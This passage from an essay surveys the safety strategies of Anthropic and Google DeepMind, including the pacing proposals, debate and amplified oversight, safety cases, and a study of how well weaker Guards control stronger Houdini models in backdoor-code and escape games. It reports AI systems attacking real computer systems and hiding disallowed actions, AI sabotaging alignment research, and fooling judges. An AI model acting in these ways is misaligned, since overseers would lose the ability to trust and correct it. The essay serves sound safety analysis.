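The advice result is good evidence that training can teach a model something broader than the examples it sees. The result from training on test-like cases is a warning, because a lab that looked only at the test score would have overestimated how broadly its training had worked. All of the experiments also used safe inputs. A fictional dilemma does not give a model a real chance to seize power, so the experiments cannot show directly what it would do with one.

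Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, studied fixes that AI agents devised for ten measurable failures, including deception. The fixes carried over to held-out tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the best fixes beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers. But the agents could use benchmarks to check whether a fix worked, and no benchmark covers a dangerous input.

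Anthropic's own researchers have not treated results like these as conclusive. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, judged most current models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median person would, he said he would probably pick Claude. But he was still very worried about future models.

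Jack Lindsey (2026) was less positive about present methods in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, in which some kinds of training carried over and one did not. But it means Anthropic cannot yet assume that a given kind of training will carry over, and Carlsmith's method requires that kind of confidence before anyone runs a dangerous system.

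Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so checking its written reasoning may catch less misbehavior.

His team has changed its work in response. For years it mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on research that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thoughts that a model does not write down and finding out why a model misbehaved. The change is a sensible response to current problems, but in 2023 Anthropic was counting on interpretability to distinguish a well-aligned model from one pretending to be aligned, and it has shifted effort away from the most ambitious version of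 that research before interpretability could make this distinction.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up.

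He gave two reasons. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if similarly misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet. He also said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

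Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he says, even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

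His proposal has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
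3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, allowing for how hard it is to verify compliance.

In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where AI builds one successor after another without people intervening or understanding.

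Anthropic immediately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That would be the pessimistic scenario from 2023, and he does not say what would change the company's mind. If the worst cases look fine until very powerful AI exists, Anthropic could easily find out too late that it is in one.

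### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

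*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the 37-day estimate would have to be about ten times too low for Anthropic's 14-day wait to delay superintelligence by a year.

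Six weeks of security work during a pause could make the next training run safer, even if dangerous AI arrives on nearly the same date. Lifland also sees value in practising the waiting period. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

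In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

### Who decides whether Anthropic is safe enough?

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf objects mainly to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. He argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that they will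 not be independent if Anthropic's funders match those salaries. He likens the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection, because he now wants a law that requires evaluators and lets the government block dangerous training or releases. Until such a law exists, Karpf's point still holds, because Anthropic's evaluators have access only with the company's permission. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the slowdown, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan (Parekh, 2026). Investors may value caution, or they may expect the delay to cost very little.

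The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but rejects the theory behind it, which he calls "operational excellence". Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The claim is true of many of today's problems, but it is unclear whether careful work with present methods is enough for superintelligence, and Lindsey's account of generalization gives some reason to doubt it.

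Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's "Race to the Top", the idea that a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its safety practices. Amodei says that when new recruits tell rival companies which practice made them choose Anthropic, the rivals often become more interested in that practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic also draws competitors into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are too low to make this worthwhile.

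### The case for keeping a lead

The writer Scott Alexander defended a version of the safety-minded company's position in *Against SURA* (October 2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness": a worried lab would stop, or its staff would quit, and they would tell the world why. Alexander would prefer a global pause, or failing that, a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. If neither is possible, he wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

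The argument for Plan C is that if a careful company quit, the others would continue, and the most dangerous work would be left to people who care less about alignment. Amodei's stated strategy is different, since he denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he wants democratic countries to stay ahead of authoritarian ones, and he expects to use any extra time in the same way as in Plan C.

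The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C is functionally the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up to beat the bad guys. A careful company that kept its promises would behave differently once it was ahead. But it would have to stop racing when its technology was most valuable, and its lead would have to be long enough to solve alignment. If Lifland is right that this takes many years, a lead of several months is too short.

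Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander has overlooked a better option. A leading lab could stop frontier training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the pause did not lead others to stop. That would limit how far the lab fell behind while testing whether its rivals would follow. Irving's pause would cover all frontier training runs, and possibly smaller-scale capabilities research, whereas Anthropic has delayed one pretraining run and continues its smaller-scale research.

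## Google DeepMind: oversight that grows with the system

While Anthropic's latest proposals are mostly about buying time, Google DeepMind's main published account is about supervision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a 145-page paper, describes how the company hopes to use AI to help people check AI, so that the checking improves as the systems do.

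### What the paper covers

Shah and colleagues make five assumptions about how AI will develop.

1. Developers will keep building frontier AI in roughly the present way, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Safety methods should therefore fit into existing training.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level, so people will need AI's help to supervise it.
3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030. Developers should be able to put the safety methods in place at short notice.
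4. Recursive self-improvement may make progress much faster. Safety research may then need AI's help to keep pace.
5. General abilities will not make large jumps as long as the inputs (compute, data and research effort) grow gradually. Shah and colleagues call this "approximate continuity".

Google DeepMind sorts severe risks into four areas. Misuse is a person using AI to do harm. Misalignment is an AI knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to take occupied seats. Mistakes are harms the AI did not foresee, such as overloading a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

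The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and staged release, to make severe harm from them much less likely, since no adversary is trying to defeat those practices. It leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. The paper therefore offers little on competition between labs, though Shah and colleagues say governance is at least as important as the technical work.

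Google DeepMind uses the example of an AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, that AGI is still too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". A Google spokesperson replied that the approach can apply to more than one definition and that a strict one is not central to the argument. That is a fair answer about oversight, because the difficulty of overseeing a system depends on how far it outperforms its overseers on a particular task. It is less convincing as a guide to when stronger safeguards must be ready, because an AI could be far above the 99th percentile at hacking and well below it at running a project.

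Such an AI would still fall short of superintelligence, whose new risks Shah and colleagues explicitly leave to future research. They think overseers have enough advantages to supervise an AI with "moderately stronger" abilities, even if the same methods would fail on a superintelligence. They expect automated researchers to overtake human ones before superintelligence arrives, so aligned AI systems would design and align their successors. This is close to OpenAI's plan, except that Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as its main aim. They warn that the plan works only if the earlier systems are aligned, since a misaligned one could sabotage research that people find hard to verify.

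Google DeepMind calls its approach a "research agenda" and "a roadmap rather than a solution". By its own description, then, it has published an agenda for the systems that come before superintelligence, not a plan for aligning superintelligence itself. It hopes that those earlier systems will help with that.

### From oversight to a safety case

Shah and colleagues want an AI to pursue the goal its developers intend, and most of their methods would work whatever that goal is. They also suggest training the AI to tell users what it is doing, check with them before taking important, irreversible actions, and pause if they unexpectedly react badly.

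To train an AI system to behave well, developers have to tell good behaviour from bad. In 2016 AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, made a good move that even expert players did not at first recognise as good, so a person rating it would have given it the wrong score. Amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's term for scalable oversight, is meant to fix this. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect.

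Debate is the paper's main example. Developers take two copies of a model and reward each for pointing out flaws in the other's work to a human judge. If one copy writes a program with a subtle flaw, the second can point it out to the judge, as Leike's AI assistant does, but it also earns a reward for doing so. The first copy gets a low score, so over time training discourages hidden flaws. The same arrangement can settle a question, with each copy arguing for a different answer.

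This relies on the critic explaining the flaw in terms the judge can follow, and on the two copies not colluding. Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), credits the company with publishing its thinking in such detail but doubts that people could understand an AI's real reasons even if another AI reported them accurately. He also points out that amplified oversight detects misalignment but fixing it is a separate step, for which the paper mostly relies on standard training.

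Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this step has a problem, since oversight takes a lot of effort and covers only the situations that come up in training. They propose robust training to widen that range. Developers search for cases where the model fails, partly by using automated adversaries, and train on those cases. They continue this process after release. Uncertainty estimation makes it more efficient. If a model can detect when its answers are uncertain, developers can focus oversight on the most uncertain cases.

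Interpretability could strengthen the whole process by exposing a model that is only trying to look aligned, testing whether a model's explanation matches its actual reasoning, and giving the judge in a debate more evidence. In 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that the research was not yet good enough for any of these uses. They also have a second line of defence, meant to limit the harm if alignment fails.

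Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares DeepMind's approach in *Import AI 407* to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but enough layers together can control the risk. He says the other frontier labs work in much the same way. Stacking helps most when the holes are in different places, but several of DeepMind's layers depend on AI judges, so an AI that learned to fool those judges in training might fool them afterwards too.

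The results are supposed to feed into a safety case, the structured argument that OpenAI also wants to use. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds for misalignment:

- **Inability.** The AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Developers show this by testing its abilities. Shah and colleagues thought this argument was appropriate for the models of 2025 but might stop applying soon.
- **Supervision.** If the AI did something harmful, people would notice and correct it in time. This one rests on the second line of defence.
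- **Incentives.** The training process rewarded the intended goal, so the AI should be pursuing it.
- **Understanding.** Developers know the model's workings well enough to certify that it is safe without trying every input. Shah and colleagues say the field is far from this.

Only the last two arguments would show that a very capable AI is aligned, and the argument from incentives is closer to being workable. It needs at least two premises, that the feedback in training was accurate and that training covered the situations the AI will meet. Amplified oversight supports the first premise, and robust training supports the second. A separate team then tries to prove a premise false, for example by building a model that fails in the way the argument rules out. Shah and colleagues admit that it is unclear how anyone could show that training covered enough situations. The gap in coverage is widest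 for Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, which developers cannot safely include in training.

### Can a weaker judge oversee a stronger AI?

The other premise, accurate feedback, is easier to test. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the AI gets stronger. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. From the results they gave every model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The ratings predict who wins:

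Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and about 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap there means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

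| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate, though much the highest, can't be compared directly with the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. Success generally fell further as the gap widened, and debate levelled off at about 50 per cent.

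The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. In each step, a model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Small steps help when extra intelligence benefits the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, it benefited the Houdini more, and a single step worked best once the gap was large. Adding steps to a chain of AI systems that align their successors would therefore not necessarily make it safer.

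Some results were encouraging for Google DeepMind. Stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge on the main set of questions, while stronger judges were more accurate. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models were better at planting flaws that worked but no better at hiding them. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier research, including work by several of Shah's co-authors, in which judges did better with help from a stronger model.

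The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for longer chains. The games were simple, and the models deceived only because they were instructed to. A 10 per cent success rate also assumes that the AI is already working against its overseer, and doesn't estimate how likely a real system is to do so. But an overseer that can handle only a cooperative AI is of little use in a safety case, and on these estimates a gap of 400 points was already too wide.

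Mowshowitz suggests a similar test that would be cheap to run, in which people who cannot program judge code with an AI's help. If they fail, there is less reason to expect experts to be able to oversee an AI far more capable than they are.

### Will there be time to adjust?

If oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows, developers can try to keep each gap small, test which oversight methods still work, and fix those that don't. They can do this only if abilities rise gradually, an assumption called approximate continuity. Yudkowsky instead expects sharp gains in ability that break several safeguards at once.

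Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements, as long as no single jump takes the AI from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. These jumps should also be rare and limited to narrow abilities, so that the AI's other weaknesses still hold it back.

Their evidence is mostly historical. Large jumps are uncommon in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, because progress requires solving many small problems, and solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Studies they cite could predict AI models' scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in training compute. Individual tasks were less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90 per cent. One was GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in compute.

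Shah and colleagues also answer Yudkowsky's argument about recursive self-improvement, which they agree could make progress drastically faster. But they count research done by AI as an input, so a huge gain in one week could still be continuous if AI systems did years' worth of research that week. People would have only that week to react, so Shah and colleagues say AI would have to speed up safety work as well. Google DeepMind therefore shares OpenAI's problem of knowing when to trust that work.

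The best-known measure of general progress is an index that Epoch AI, a research group, builds from many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering. In another analysis, it put the rate at about 8 points a year until April 2024. By November 2026 the record was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. A rise of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score of about 137 would have given roughly 167, so Fable 5.2 arrived about half a year ahead of that trend. Progress has sped up, but this is hardly the kind of leap Yudkowsky describes. The index is only indirect evidence, though, because it tracks progress by date and the assumption is about inputs.

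The results were different on a test of one particular ability, hacking into a computer network. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off all three models' safeguards. A real attack would therefore be harder, but the lack of safeguards cannot explain why only the Astra models succeeded.

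A steady index can hide a change like this partly because it combines so many tests. In a simple average of fifty tests, one test rising from 0 to 100 per cent adds only two points. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but any overall score will dilute a sudden change in one ability.

On long tasks, small improvements in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the chance of finishing. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and the AI has the same independent chance of completing each. If that chance is 90 per cent, it finishes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent if the chance is 99 per cent. The AI Security Institute saw a milder version of this effect on an easier 32-step network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten.

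So measuring partial success may give some warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already solved 17 per cent of the company's hard hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent, though neither solved any at the top level. But it is hard to predict from such scores when an AI will become reliable, and forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

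This evidence supports approximate continuity fairly well for general ability, but safeguards have to withstand particular abilities. Zero Energy appears to violate the condition that an AI should not go from unable to reliable in one jump. It does not violate the condition that jumps should stay narrow, and progress could still be continuous with inputs if Astra took far more compute and research than Sol. But an unexpected jump in hacking ability is especially bad, because an AI that is good at hacking can attack the systems meant to contain it.

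Mowshowitz calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He argues that behaviour may change abruptly once a new strategy starts to work, even if abilities rise gradually. Shah and colleagues consider such threshold effects the most compelling argument against their assumption, but expect the impact to be small because jumps are rare in other fields. Mowshowitz accepts planning mainly for gradual progress, provided there is also a plan for a sudden jump. He wants Google to decide in advance who can raise the alarm, when they must do it and what happens next, because during a jump there would be little time to decide and strong pressure to carry on.
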